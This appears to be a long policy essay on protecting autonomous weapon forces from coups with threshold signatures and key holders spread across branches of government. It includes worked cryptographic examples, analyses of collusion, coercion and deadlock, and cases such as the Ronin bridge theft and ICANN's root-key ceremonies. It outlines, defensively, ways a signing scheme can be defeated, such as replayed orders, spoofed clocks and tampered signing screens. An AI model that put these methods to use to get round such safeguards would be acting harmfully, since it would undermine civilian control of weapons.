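The secret is f(0), which any three holders can find by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weight for holder *i* is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other two holders *j*. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so they calculate 3·4 − 3·11 + 15 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. For holders 2, 4 and 5 the weights are 9, 12 and 14 (modulo 17), and their weighted sum is 487, which is also 11 modulo 17.

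If holders 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out that the secret is 3·4 − 3·11 + *y*, or *y* − 21, modulo 17, where *y* is holder 3's share. If *y* is 0 the secret is 13, if *y* is 1 it is 14, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Each is equally likely because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, so the two conspirators know no more about the secret than an outsider. The polynomial 5 + 12x + 4x², for example, also gives them the shares 4 and 11, but its secret is 5. With ordinary arithmetic, they could have learned something about the secret from their shares. If the coefficients were positive, for example, a first share of 21 would rule out any secret above 21.

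Anyone could guess a number below 17, so real schemes use very large primes, such as one slightly above 2²⁵². A share is then 32 bytes long, which few people could memorize, so each holder needs a device to store it, and a thief may be able to steal the device. Blakley independently published a geometric method in the same year as Shamir, in *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys*. Each share is a plane, or the equivalent in more dimensions, and the secret is the point where enough of them meet.

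### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir gave the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives would put magnetic cards into a device, which would rebuild the signing key, sign the cheque and destroy the key. But the whole key would briefly exist in one place, and anyone who had tampered with the device could copy it and from then on sign cheques without the executives. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US standards agency, describes any single party with access to the whole key as a failure point for the entire system.

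Threshold signatures remove that moment. The best-known version builds on the Schnorr signature, whose main part is

z = r + c·s.

Here *s* is the secret key, *r* is a random number that the signer uses only once, and *c* is a number calculated from the message and some public values. Because *s* is a weighted sum of the shares, each holder can calculate part of *c*·*s* alone.

Suppose *c* is 5. One person with the whole key would calculate 5·11 = 55, or 4 modulo 17. Holder 1 instead calculates 5·3·4 = 60, or 9. Holder 2 gets 5·(−3)·11 = −165, or 5, and holder 3 gets 5·1·15 = 75, or 7. The three results add up to 21, which is also 4 modulo 17, without anyone reassembling the key. Each holder also adds a random number to the result before sending it, because otherwise anyone who saw holder 1's 9 could work out that holder's share.

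Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, also known as RFC 9591, set out a full procedure:

1. At least *m* holders each create two one-time random numbers and send out a commitment to each, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. A coordinator sends the holders the message and everyone's commitments. Each holder checks them and returns a partial signature, which the arithmetic ties to that message and that group of signers.
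3. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and checks the total against the public key.

The coordinator holds no secrets, so even a corrupt coordinator working with *m* − 1 corrupt holders can't forge a signature, though the coordinator can prevent one. Any chosen holder can also spoil an attempt by refusing to participate or by sending an invalid part. The coordinator can identify who sent an invalid part and try again without that person. Holders must never reuse a random number, because doing so can expose the key.

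Ordinary software for Ed25519, a widely used signature method, can check signatures made with one version of FROST. A manufacturer could therefore require several people to approve a drone's orders without changing how the drone checks them. However, the signature does not show which holders produced it, so investigators of an illegal order would depend on records kept by the holders and the coordinator. A government that wants the weapon to record who approved an order can have it check a separate signature from each person.

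### A key that nobody has seen

The dealer in the worked example knows the secret and could keep a copy. In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons called schemes with a dealer "autocratic" because everyone must trust the one party who chooses the secret. This is a serious flaw for a state worried about coups, because a dealer who sides with the plotters can sign orders alone, or issue new shares to their supporters as soon as the old holders are dismissed.

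Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each of the five holders picks a random polynomial, keeps one of its values and sends one to each of the others. Each holder's share is the sum of the value they kept and the four they received. The key is the sum of the polynomials' five secret constant terms. If these were 2, 9, 14, 5 and 15, the key would be 45 modulo 17, or 11, and nobody would have seen it. Holders also publish commitments to their polynomials, which lets the others catch anyone who sends inconsistent values.

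After that, plotters who appoint a new official need the help of *m* existing holders to make a share for that person. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of their protocol and describe only the dealer method, in an appendix. A government that bought a system built on FROST would therefore have to find out how the system's makers had created the key.

Shares can also leak over the years, so holders should replace them from time to time. Shamir proposed choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term, which keeps the secret unchanged. Adding 5x + 2x² to the example gives 11 + 8x + 9x², and the shares become 11, 12, 14, 0 and 4. A thief with the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and the new share of holder 3 would calculate 3·4 − 3·11 + 14 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, instead of the secret, 11.

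Renewing the key shares helps only if the holders destroy their old ones. Three retired officials who kept theirs could still sign, because renewal doesn't change the key. To stop them, the government would have to make every weapon accept only a new key, and anyone able to do that could also bypass the current holders.

### Rules that need several branches

A 3-of-5 rule offers little protection against a self-coup if the president appoints three of the five holders. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, worked on stricter rules. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), he called threshold schemes a natural generalization of the two-man rule for nuclear weapons, but thought real applications needed more. One of his examples was a treaty under which an action would need approval from two members of a Russian team and two members of an American one, so extra approvals from one team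 couldn't replace a missing approval from the other.

A constitution could treat branches of government the same way. An order might need approval from two of three key holders in the defence ministry, two of three on a legislative committee that includes the opposition, and one of two judges. Shamir had proposed a simpler scheme that gives important people more shares. In his example, the company's president has three shares, enough to sign alone.

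Giving some holders extra shares can't guarantee that every branch takes part. Suppose there are two executive holders, E1 and E2, and two legislators, L1 and L2, and approval requires one of each. E1 and L1 together must reach the threshold *T*, and so must E2 and L2, so the four people's shares add up to at least 2*T*. But E1 and E2 together must fall short of *T*, and so must L1 and L2, so the same shares add up to less than 2*T*. No distribution of shares satisfies both conditions. The easiest solution is to give each branch its own key, split among its holders, and have the weapon require a signature from every branch.

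The most general form of such a rule lists every group entitled to act. Simmons, in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, calls this list a concurrence scheme. Lawmakers could check the list for combinations they never meant to allow, which are especially likely in rules with ranks. In one of Simmons's examples, two colonels or three majors can launch a tactical missile, so one colonel and two majors should be able to as well. Armed forces want such alternatives so that an enemy can't paralyse them by killing a commander, but a plotter can use them too. If Sokov's account of the terminals is right, such an alternative gave two generals in Moscow in 1991 the power to order a launch once the president had gone silent.

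Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, proposed a partial remedy. Twelve officers at a missile battery receive their shares in peacetime, but even all twelve together can't launch. If their commander expects an attack on headquarters and sends one more piece of information, any two officers can launch. When the danger passes, the missile's enabling code changes and the old pieces stop working. The equipment also produces a value that proves to the commander that the change has taken effect. The scheme restrains the officers but not the commander, who can activate it at any time.

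### A possible origin in nuclear locks

PALs may have helped bring about public-key cryptography, which signatures depend on. At a colloquium for Simmons's retirement, Jim Frazer, a former chief cryptographer of the NSA, said that Kennedy's 1962 order to install the locks had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Simmons agreed, although he had said minutes earlier that he first learned of it from a column in *Scientific American*.

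Bellovin tried to confirm the story. Historians have better evidence that British government cryptographers were first, in the early 1970s, but they invented public-key encryption. He therefore guessed that the NSA had invented the digital signature, perhaps because it needed to prove that an arming code was genuine. This would also fit Wiesner's hope that locks would deter troops, since a signature makes it hard for people to deny what they approved. The agency may instead have wanted to load codes into weapons without ever sending them unencrypted.

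He found no document that settles the matter. Engineers built a prototype PAL that used public-key methods in the late 1980s, but it never entered service. The case for the NSA therefore rests on statements that two well-placed people made roughly thirty years after the event, so it is plausible but unproven.

### What was ready by late 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no standard for threshold signatures. In January 2026 it called for teams to submit specifications, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. Experts will examine the submissions in public, and NIST may use the results to shape later recommendations. NIST lists 60 entries from three rounds of previews. It scheduled the last preview talks for 13 October 2026 and has yet to confirm a deadline for full submissions. Its own notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since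 2022, and Connolly and colleagues state that their document isn't a standard either.

A large enough quantum computer could break FROST, as it could break ordinary Schnorr signatures, which is a concern for weapons that may stay in service for decades. At least three entries on NIST's list are threshold versions of ML-DSA, a standard signature method designed to resist quantum computers, but they are still at the preview stage. NIST's guidance also doesn't cover national security information, so a weapons programme would probably need separate approval from the NSA.

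A government wouldn't have to wait for any of this, because a weapon can already check several ordinary signatures with standard methods. An order signed this way would be longer than one with a threshold signature, and the weapon would have to store more public keys.

### A mission authorization

A mission authorization is a signed permission that lets autonomous weapons operate in a stated area, for a stated time and purpose. An invented example might read as follows, with the signatures covering every other line:

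| Field | Content | What each drone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | 418 | The number is higher than that of the last order it accepted |
| Drones | Serial numbers 201 to 212 | Its own number is in the range |
| Area | Northern border strip, given as four corner coordinates | Its position is inside the area, before and during flight |
| Time | 06:00 on 3 May to 06:00 on 4 May, UTC | Its clock is between the two times |
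| Purpose | Stop armed vehicles that cross the border | Nothing, beyond loading the matching mission program |
| Force allowed | Vehicles only, never people on foot | Its weapon controls are set to these limits |
| Software | Fingerprint of the approved version | Its own software has the same fingerprint |
| Signatures | Defence ministry, legislative committee, judges | All three are valid under the public keys it stores |

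A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file so that any change to the file should produce a different number. If any check fails, the drone doesn't start the mission.

The order includes a number and an end time because the signatures themselves never expire. Without them, anyone who recorded this order could send it again next year, and all three signatures would still be valid. But if the drone sets its clock by satellite signals, someone who can fake those signals can make an old order look current. The drone would then reject the order only if it had already accepted order 418 or a later one. A drone could instead generate a random number before each mission and require the holders to include it in the order, but it would then have to be in contact with them every time.

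An end time on a permission also reduces the need to cancel orders by radio. Simmons considered remotely controlled mines, which a country must be able to switch off before its own convoy passes. The convoy's commander needs to know that the mines are off, but if the mines transmit their status, the enemy can locate them. A permission that expires avoids part of this problem, provided the clocks work.

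If the mathematics is sound, the drone stores the right public keys and nobody has a complete secret key, the three signatures prove two things. In each branch, someone used enough shares to meet that branch's threshold on exactly this text, and nobody has altered the text since. They do not prove any of the following:

- That the lawful holders used the shares. A thief with enough of their devices would produce the same signature.
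- That the holders agreed freely, or knew what they were signing. A tampered screen could show a border patrol while the device signed an order for the capital. Connolly and colleagues recommend that the signers' software check the content of a message before signing it.
- When the holders signed. The dates are only part of the text, so officials could have signed the order months earlier, and some may since have lost office.
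- That the order is legal, or that its description is true. The drone can compare coordinates, but it can't tell whether "armed vehicles" is a plotter's name for buses full of protesters.
- That the drone will obey the limits. The signatures restrain only a machine whose software performs the checks.

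## Collusion, coercion and deadlock among key holders

Key holders may wrongly approve an order because they are plotting together, acting at gunpoint or looking at a false screen. Deadlock occurs when a lawful order fails because too few holders can or will approve it. Each extra required approval lowers the first risk and raises the second.

### How many should have to agree

Suppose each of five key holders has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot and a 20 percent chance of being out of reach when a lawful order needs approval. Both numbers are invented, and for now all the chances are independent. Plotters capture a 3-of-5 rule if at least three holders join them. If each joins with probability *p*, that happens with probability

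10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

which is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.86 percent, when *p* is 0.1. A lawful order fails under the same rule if at least three holders are out of reach, so the same formula with *p* = 0.2 gives the chance of deadlock.

| Rule | Chance that plotters get enough keys | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.67% |
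| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 26% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring four approvals instead of three makes capture about 19 times less likely, but more than a quarter of lawful orders then fail. Adding holders can reduce both risks. Under the same assumptions, plotters have a 0.089 percent chance of capturing a 5-of-9 rule, and a lawful order has a 2.0 percent chance of failing. But the new holders must be as trustworthy and independent as the old ones, and a government may struggle to find nine such people.

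The table does not cover deliberate refusal. A strict rule makes the force hard to capture, but it also lets a few holders paralyse it. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two plotters can block every order, and the chance of at least two plotters among the five is 8.1 percent.

### Keys that fall together

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the holders act independently. Suppose a leader appoints three of the five holders, has a 10 percent chance of turning against the constitution, and can count on all three appointees. Plotters would then control enough holders to approve an order under a 3-of-5 rule at least 10 percent of the time. If the holders otherwise behave as in the table, the total is about 10.8 percent, more than 12 times the figure for independent holders. If the leader appoints only two, it falls to about 3.5 percent, because the leader still has to win over one of the other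 three. A leader should therefore appoint too few holders either to approve an order or to block one. In Pakistan, most of the custodians now answer to the army chief, so no choice of *m* and *n* among them would meet this test.

A 2022 theft from Ronin, a blockchain network that the company Sky Mavis ran for the online game *Axie Infinity*, shows how a rule that looks strong can depend on one organization. Players moved cryptocurrency in and out through a "bridge", and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis controlled four of them, and another belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate body connected with the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access, so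 Sky Mavis still had access to the five signatures needed for a withdrawal.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attackers deceived one Sky Mavis employee and from there gained access to the company's four validators. They then used the forgotten permission to get the Axie DAO's signature. On 23 March 2022 they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar, together worth roughly $625 million according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization.

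Suppose a system requires signatures from five of nine validators, and attackers have an independent 10 percent chance of compromising each one. Their chance of compromising at least five is 0.089 percent. If one company holds four of the keys and fails as a unit, the chance rises to about 4.1 percent. If that company can also sign for a fifth validator, the chance is 10 percent, the same as if it held the only key. The rule is five of nine in all three cases, so checking only the rule would not reveal the added risk.

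Sky Mavis had lowered the threshold to five to avoid deadlock, because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. This kept a single company from approving withdrawals, but any two validators could now block them, so Sky Mavis, which still had four, could do so by itself.

The forged withdrawals also went unnoticed for six days. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large outflows, and the company learned of the theft only when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. A machine that only checks signatures won't raise an alarm if they are correct. Every holder of a military key would need to receive a separate record of each order, so that those who hadn't approved it would learn of it.

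Key holders who are independent of each other may still rely on the same equipment. In February 2025 thieves stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by disguising a malicious transaction as an ordinary transfer when its authorized signers reviewed it. Another signer would have helped little if shown the same false information. For a weapon order, each branch of government would need its own device, preferably from a different supplier, to work out the area, time and permitted force from the exact text that branch is about to sign.

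The managers of the internet's root key have tried hard to choose independent holders. The domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and the root key lets computers check that the system's top-level records are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA team. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part before anyone can use the key. The officers come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, a company that also helps to manage the root. Restoring the key from its backup takes five of the seven members of a different group.

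IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* adds that the holders should be as culturally and geographically varied as possible. They are unpaid, and IANA can retire them after five years, but it replaces at most one officer per ceremony for long service. A similar limit would slow a leader trying to fill a panel of key holders with loyalists. The weakness is that IANA also selects the holders and can dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year. That may be acceptable for the internet, where many outsiders watch the process, but a president who picked the people meant to restrain him would deserve less trust.

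### A lost key and a jammed safe

Key holders can cause a deadlock without disagreeing. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers, held its 2025 election with a voting system that split the decryption key among three trustees. All three had to take part in decrypting the votes, so that no two could collude to learn individual votes or determine the result. One trustee lost his key, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The society cancelled the election and reran it, with voting open from 21 November to 20 December. The trustee resigned, and the society decided to require only two of three trustees in future.

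Suppose each trustee has an independent 2 percent chance of losing a key. The old rule, which required all three keys, then fails 5.9 percent of the time, and the new one, which requires two of the three, fails about 0.12 percent of the time. But the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old one was meant to prevent, as readers pointed out in the comments on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One reader proposed requiring three of five keys. Two trustees could not then decrypt the votes on their own, and the election would survive the loss of any two keys. The chance of losing three or more would be about 0.008 percent.

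A government under attack can't postpone its defence the way an organisation can rerun an election a month later, so it has to find out beforehand whether any keys are missing. IANA requires holders of backup shares of the root key to prove once a year that they still have them. A similar drill for military keys would also show how long it takes to reach enough holders on an ordinary night, which would be better evidence for choosing *m* than a made-up figure of 20 percent.

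In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed the holders of the root key, though they were willing to act. ICANN normally brings them together every three months to sign the records that the internet will need for the next quarter. On 11 February, a day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff couldn't open one of the safes that held material for it. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported that the service was in no danger and that a complete replica of the site in Virginia could host the ceremony. Repair work began that Friday. The next day, Davies's *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) announced that workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony was due to start about three days late.

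The delay did no harm because IANA had left time to spare and had a second site. More holders would not have helped, since they all needed the same safe. A military scheme can have similar shared weak points, such as a single network that carries every approval or a single firm that repairs every signing device.

The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later. ICANN had spread the key holders around the world to reduce the risk of collusion, and now they couldn't travel. Without a ceremony, computers that check the signatures would have begun rejecting the internet's records in July 2020. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) lists four options in order of preference:

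1. Hold the ceremony in Virginia as planned, with at least three of the outside key holders.
2. Use only holders who lived in the United States. There were exactly three for that site, so one illness would have stopped the ceremony.
3. Hold it in California with local staff and no outside holders in the room.
4. Stop signing, and ask network operators around the world to switch off their checks.

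ICANN took the third course, with its board's approval. Kühne reports that four holders gave their credentials to IANA staff, who acted as their surrogates. According to ICANN's *Conducting a key signing ceremony in the face of COVID-19*, the holders sent the credentials separately to different employees. On 23 April seven people carried out the ceremony while the holders followed remotely. ICANN streamed it online, and its plan called for an outside auditor to supervise.

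The emergency plan showed that the holders had less power than the rule of three suggested. Crypto officers' smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes in ICANN's own buildings, and each officer has the key to a box. All the cards have the same PIN, which is in the published policy. In March 2020, Kim Davies, who runs IANA, suggested that the credentials could be used without their holders if the holders sent in their keys or staff drilled the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020), replying on a mailing list, warned that access without the holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system.

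The cameras, seals and audits around the root key would make misuse hard to hide, which is probably enough to deter an organization that depends on public trust. But plotters in the middle of a coup may not care who finds out, so in a military scheme the holders should keep their shares on their own devices, outside buildings that the armed forces control.

### Key holders at gunpoint

Soldiers who can drag a president out of bed, as they did in Libreville in 1964, can make him enter a code. With several key holders, plotters have to seize several people at about the same time or steal their devices. Suppose any three of five holders can authorize the weapons. If plotters have a 20 percent chance of seizing each holder, and these chances are independent, they get at least three with probability 5.8 percent. At 40 percent each, the probability is 32 percent. A single raid may be enough if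 all five are meeting in one bunker.

Collusion and coercion also reinforce each other. Bunn thinks countries with nuclear material should plan for insiders and outsiders working together, and a simple example supports this. If each holder has a 10 percent chance of joining the plot, and the plotters have a 20 percent chance of seizing each one who doesn't, they get at least three of five keys with probability 14 percent. That is about twice the sum of their chances using collusion alone and coercion alone, because they can combine keys from willing holders and hostages.

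Dispersing key holders makes them harder to seize simultaneously. The root-key holders live in different countries and meet only for ceremonies, and military key holders could live in different cities, protected by different police forces. They don't need to meet, because they can make a threshold signature remotely. But people who never meet rely on communications, which plotters can cut, as the KGB cut Gorbachev's. Whoever runs the telephone network can stop a signature from getting through but can't forge one. The holders therefore need several routes run by different organizations, some of which could be slow, such as a courier with a memory card.

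Governments must also decide whether to keep the holders' names secret. IANA publishes the name and country of residence of each root-key holder, which helps outsiders judge whether the holders are independent. With a similar list of military key holders, plotters would know whom to kidnap. Secrecy would probably not protect against a self-coup, since the leader is likely to know the names, and it would keep the public from noticing if the leader replaced some of the holders. Governments could compromise by publishing which institutions hold keys and how they choose the holders, while keeping addresses and travel plans secret.

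A duress signal lets a hostage secretly warn that an approval isn't voluntary. Each key holder might have two PINs, one that approves an order and one that appears to approve it but warns the other holders. Banks can use such signals because a cashier can hand over money while the police are on their way. A drone force can't carry out the captors' order, but if the machines stay on the ground, the captors will soon work out what happened and may harm the hostage.

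A compulsory delay would make a duress signal more useful. If every order to operate in the capital took effect two hours after approval, the captors would expect nothing to happen during that time, and the other holders could use those two hours to cancel the order or hide. If the captors controlled the coordinator in the FROST procedure, a hostage who deliberately spoiled his part of the signature would expose himself, so the duress signal has to produce a part that looks valid.

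If a duress signal cancelled an order outright, any holder who had joined a plot could block a lawful order by pretending to be a hostage. If each of five holders independently has a 10 percent chance of having joined, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one has. A safer design would ignore the approval of the holder who sent the signal and alert the rest, so that three other holders could still authorize the order.

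### Exceptions that let someone round the lock

Governments that fear deadlock often authorize someone in advance to act without the usual approval. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies when they couldn't reach him. This made the weapons harder to disable by killing the president or cutting his communications, but a commander might have had to decide alone whether the emergency was real.

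The Soviet Union dealt with the same problem partly through Perimeter, a system for almost automatic retaliation. The General Staff had to activate it first, so it was less likely than a fully automatic system to retaliate because of a broken cable. But the generals who could activate it were among the people the political leaders needed to control.

An emergency exception can undo a strict rule. Under the 4-of-5 rule in the table, too few holders are available 26 percent of the time. Suppose one commander may then act alone and has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot. The plotters then have a 2.6 percent chance of succeeding by this route, more than 50 times the 0.046 percent chance of capturing four keys. If they can cause the emergency themselves, by seizing two holders or jamming their communications, they can make the commander the sole key holder whenever they choose, and their chance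 approaches 10 percent.

Most exceptions depend on a sign of disaster, such as silence from the leadership or a report of an attack, and plotters may be able to fake that sign. A delay helps only if it is long enough. A rule that dropped from four approvals to three after 24 hours would have loosened well before the Moscow coup ended. A one-week delay might outlast a coup, but a country facing a real invasion could lose most of that week waiting. A government could set a longer delay for orders to operate in its own cities than for orders to defend its borders.

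Signing in advance is a narrower exception. At the April 2020 ceremony, ICANN produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three so that it wouldn't need the key holders again that year. It kept the later signatures and released them on schedule. IANA's policy normally bars signatures that are valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead, but ICANN had updated it to allow for such emergencies. The key holders of an autonomous force could likewise sign a series of dated authorizations for border patrols. Someone who stole them could order only patrols along that border on those dates, whereas a commander with general emergency permission can also choose the target. But signing in advance gives the holders less power to change their minds, and an authorization signed nine months ahead could take effect under a different government from the one that approved it.

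### Whom a frozen force helps

Whether deadlock protects a government depends on what other forces each side has. In an army of 100 equal units, for example, 60 might be automated and locked under a rule with several key holders. Of the 40 units with human crews, 15 might join the plotters, 5 defend the government, and 20 stay in barracks to see who wins.

| State of the automated force | Government side | Plotters' side |
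|---|---|---|
| Lawful holders can authorize it | 65 | 15 |
| Deadlocked | 5 | 15 |
| Plotters control the keys | 5 | 75 |

The plotters can gain the advantage without capturing the machines. Once the machines stop, the plotters' 15 percent of the army outnumbers the government's active defenders three to one. The crewed units then decide the outcome, much as soldiers do in coups today, but a faction needs far fewer of them. Even if all 20 waiting units sided with the government, it would have 25 units instead of 85 with the machines working.

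If a frozen force is as useful to the plotters as a captured one, a 2-of-5 rule and a 4-of-5 rule both fail when two holders join the plot, because two can approve an order under the first and block one under the second. Each has an 8.1 percent chance of failing in this way, compared with 0.86 percent for a 3-of-5 rule, under which plotters need three holders to approve or block an order. Raising the threshold from a majority to near unanimity therefore makes the government more vulnerable to a faction that has troops of its own.

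A deadlock among key holders can hinder a self-coup if the leader needs autonomous weapons to carry it out. Suppose soldiers are unwilling to clear a parliament, as they were in Seoul in 2024, and the leader turns to autonomous weapons instead. If the key holders refuse, the leader still has to rely on the reluctant soldiers. A high threshold makes it easier to block the order, since two holders can stop it by refusing if four of five must approve. But a deadlock may help a leader who has a loyal presidential guard, because it stops the rest of the force.

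A government could set different thresholds for different orders, as IANA does for using the root key and for restoring it. Operations in the capital might need approval from four of five key holders, while defending military bases and the key holders themselves might need three. The threshold for ordering the machines to stand down needs as much care, because if any one official can stop them, that official could let plotters who already have soldiers in the streets take the city.

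## Why a launch lock fits poorly on forces that operate all day

People who hold the keys to a nuclear weapon can reasonably expect never to approve its use. No government has used one in war since August 1945, so a lock can stay shut for decades without hindering its owner much. An army that flies drones every day would need its key holders every day too, and each late or missing approval would ground drones that soldiers were counting on.

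Nuclear forces also work around the clock, with crews on alert and submarines on patrol, but their locks and launch codes cover steps that nobody takes in an ordinary year. A drone force at war uses its weapons every day. Even nuclear forces unlock some weapons in advance to stay ready, since technicians open the PAL before they mount a warhead on a silo or submarine missile.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous drones |
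|---|---|---|
| Normal state | In storage or on alert, unused | In use every day during a war |
| Decisions to use force | None since 1945 | Possibly thousands a day |
| Time allowed | Minutes, if an attack is on its way | Seconds for air defence, hours or days for a planned deployment |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a ballistic missile | Operators can call a drone back while the link works |
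| Communications | One short message | A link to each drone, often under jamming |
| Number and cost | A few thousand American warheads, each costly and individually tracked | Many thousands, cheap enough to lose |
| Captured unit | Rebuilding it takes a weapons laboratory | A replacement computer may be enough |

Drone actions are easier to reverse than nuclear ones, and one wrongful drone strike does far less harm than a nuclear explosion, so no army is likely to accept nuclear-style delays to prevent a single bad strike. In a coup, the danger comes from many orders together, some of which may look harmless.

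### Twelve thousand approvals a day

A force of 2,000 drones that each fly six sorties, or separate flights, a day would fly 12,000 sorties. If three key holders must approve every sortie and each takes 30 seconds, the approvals would take 300 person-hours a day.

An army could staff this. It would take 38 approvers working eight-hour shifts without breaks, and a force of 2,000 drones would probably need far more people than that for charging, arming and repairs. The bigger problem is that the approvers could not be the people best suited to the role. A scheme with several key holders works best with a few prominent and independent people, such as judges and legislators from rival parties. Three such people would each face 100 hours of work a day, so they would have to hand the job to clerks, whom somebody else hires, manages and can dismiss.

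Emergencies would strain the system further. If all 2,000 drones had to take off at once to meet an attack and about 13 approvers were on duty, clearing them all would take nearly four hours.

The obvious remedy is to let each authorization cover more drones for longer.

| Each authorization covers | Authorizations a day | Approvers' total time a day | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sortie | 12,000 | 300 hours | One flight |
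| 50 drones for four hours | 240 | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| All 2,000 drones for a day | 1 | 90 seconds | 24 hours |

A single daily approval gives very little protection against a coup. If three honest officials unlock the force at six in the morning, a faction that controls the ordinary chain of command can use it until six the next morning. The plotters in Libreville took power in one night, and President Yoon's martial law in Seoul ended before dawn.

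The middle option is more promising, since each of three approvers would work only two hours a day. But every group needs a valid authorization to keep flying, so a faction that moved just after a renewal would control the whole force for almost four hours. Staggering the renewals would cut the average to two hours. Limits on where the drones could operate would also reduce what the faction could do in that time, as long as the drones enforced them.

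Software updates would add to the work. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that AI models benefit from retraining on recent data from the war zone, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. If a mission authorization names an approved software version, somebody has to approve each new version, perhaps before testing is finished, or the drones must fight with old software. Nuclear warheads seldom raise this problem because their designs change slowly.

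### Approvers who stop looking

Someone who spends 30 seconds on each order would see 960 in an eight-hour shift, nearly all routine. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, argues that human supervision under such conditions turns into "rubber-stamping". It blames short decision times, the speed of the machines, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

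The group is arguing for legislation and is concerned with operators who supervise strikes, so its argument is only indirect evidence about officials guarding against a coup. But approvers can fail in the same way without time pressure. At Minot in 2007, successive groups of handlers seem to have assumed that someone else had checked the missiles. The people who signed the disguised Bybit transaction in 2025 approved what their screens showed them.

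Suppose a plotter slips one unlawful order into the day's 12,000. If each of three attentive approvers has an independent 90 percent chance of spotting it, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If boredom cuts each one's chance to 20 percent, all three will miss it 51 percent of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a good disguise would probably fool everyone.

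Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law that gives a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defensive systems that have to react immediately. Five seconds might be enough for an operator to see that a supposed tank is a bus, but not to find out who sent a drone to the capital and why. A commander who had joined a plot could also waive the rule. The proposal might well prevent hasty mistakes by loyal operators, but it would do little against a coup.

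Elise Annett and James Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, doubt that a final approval gives people much control. They argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time someone is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving few options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead build the commander's intentions into the software in advance, as limits on everything it does. They report no test of this idea. Their approach would also give great power to whoever sets those limits, so a state worried about coups would have to guard that step as carefully as the order to fire.

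The US military may be moving towards even less human approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a passage about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

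If the doctrine's forecast is right, people will go from approving strikes to vetoing them, and a strike will go ahead if a tired or frightened supervisor does nothing. A veto also requires someone to be watching. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

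### Jammed links and cheap airframes

The Pentagon can order a nuclear launch with one message of about 150 characters. If every drone strike needed approval from headquarters, each drone would need a working link near an enemy trying to cut it. Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links drones depend on. To get around jamming, an operator can steer a drone close to its target and let autonomous software finish the attack without the link.

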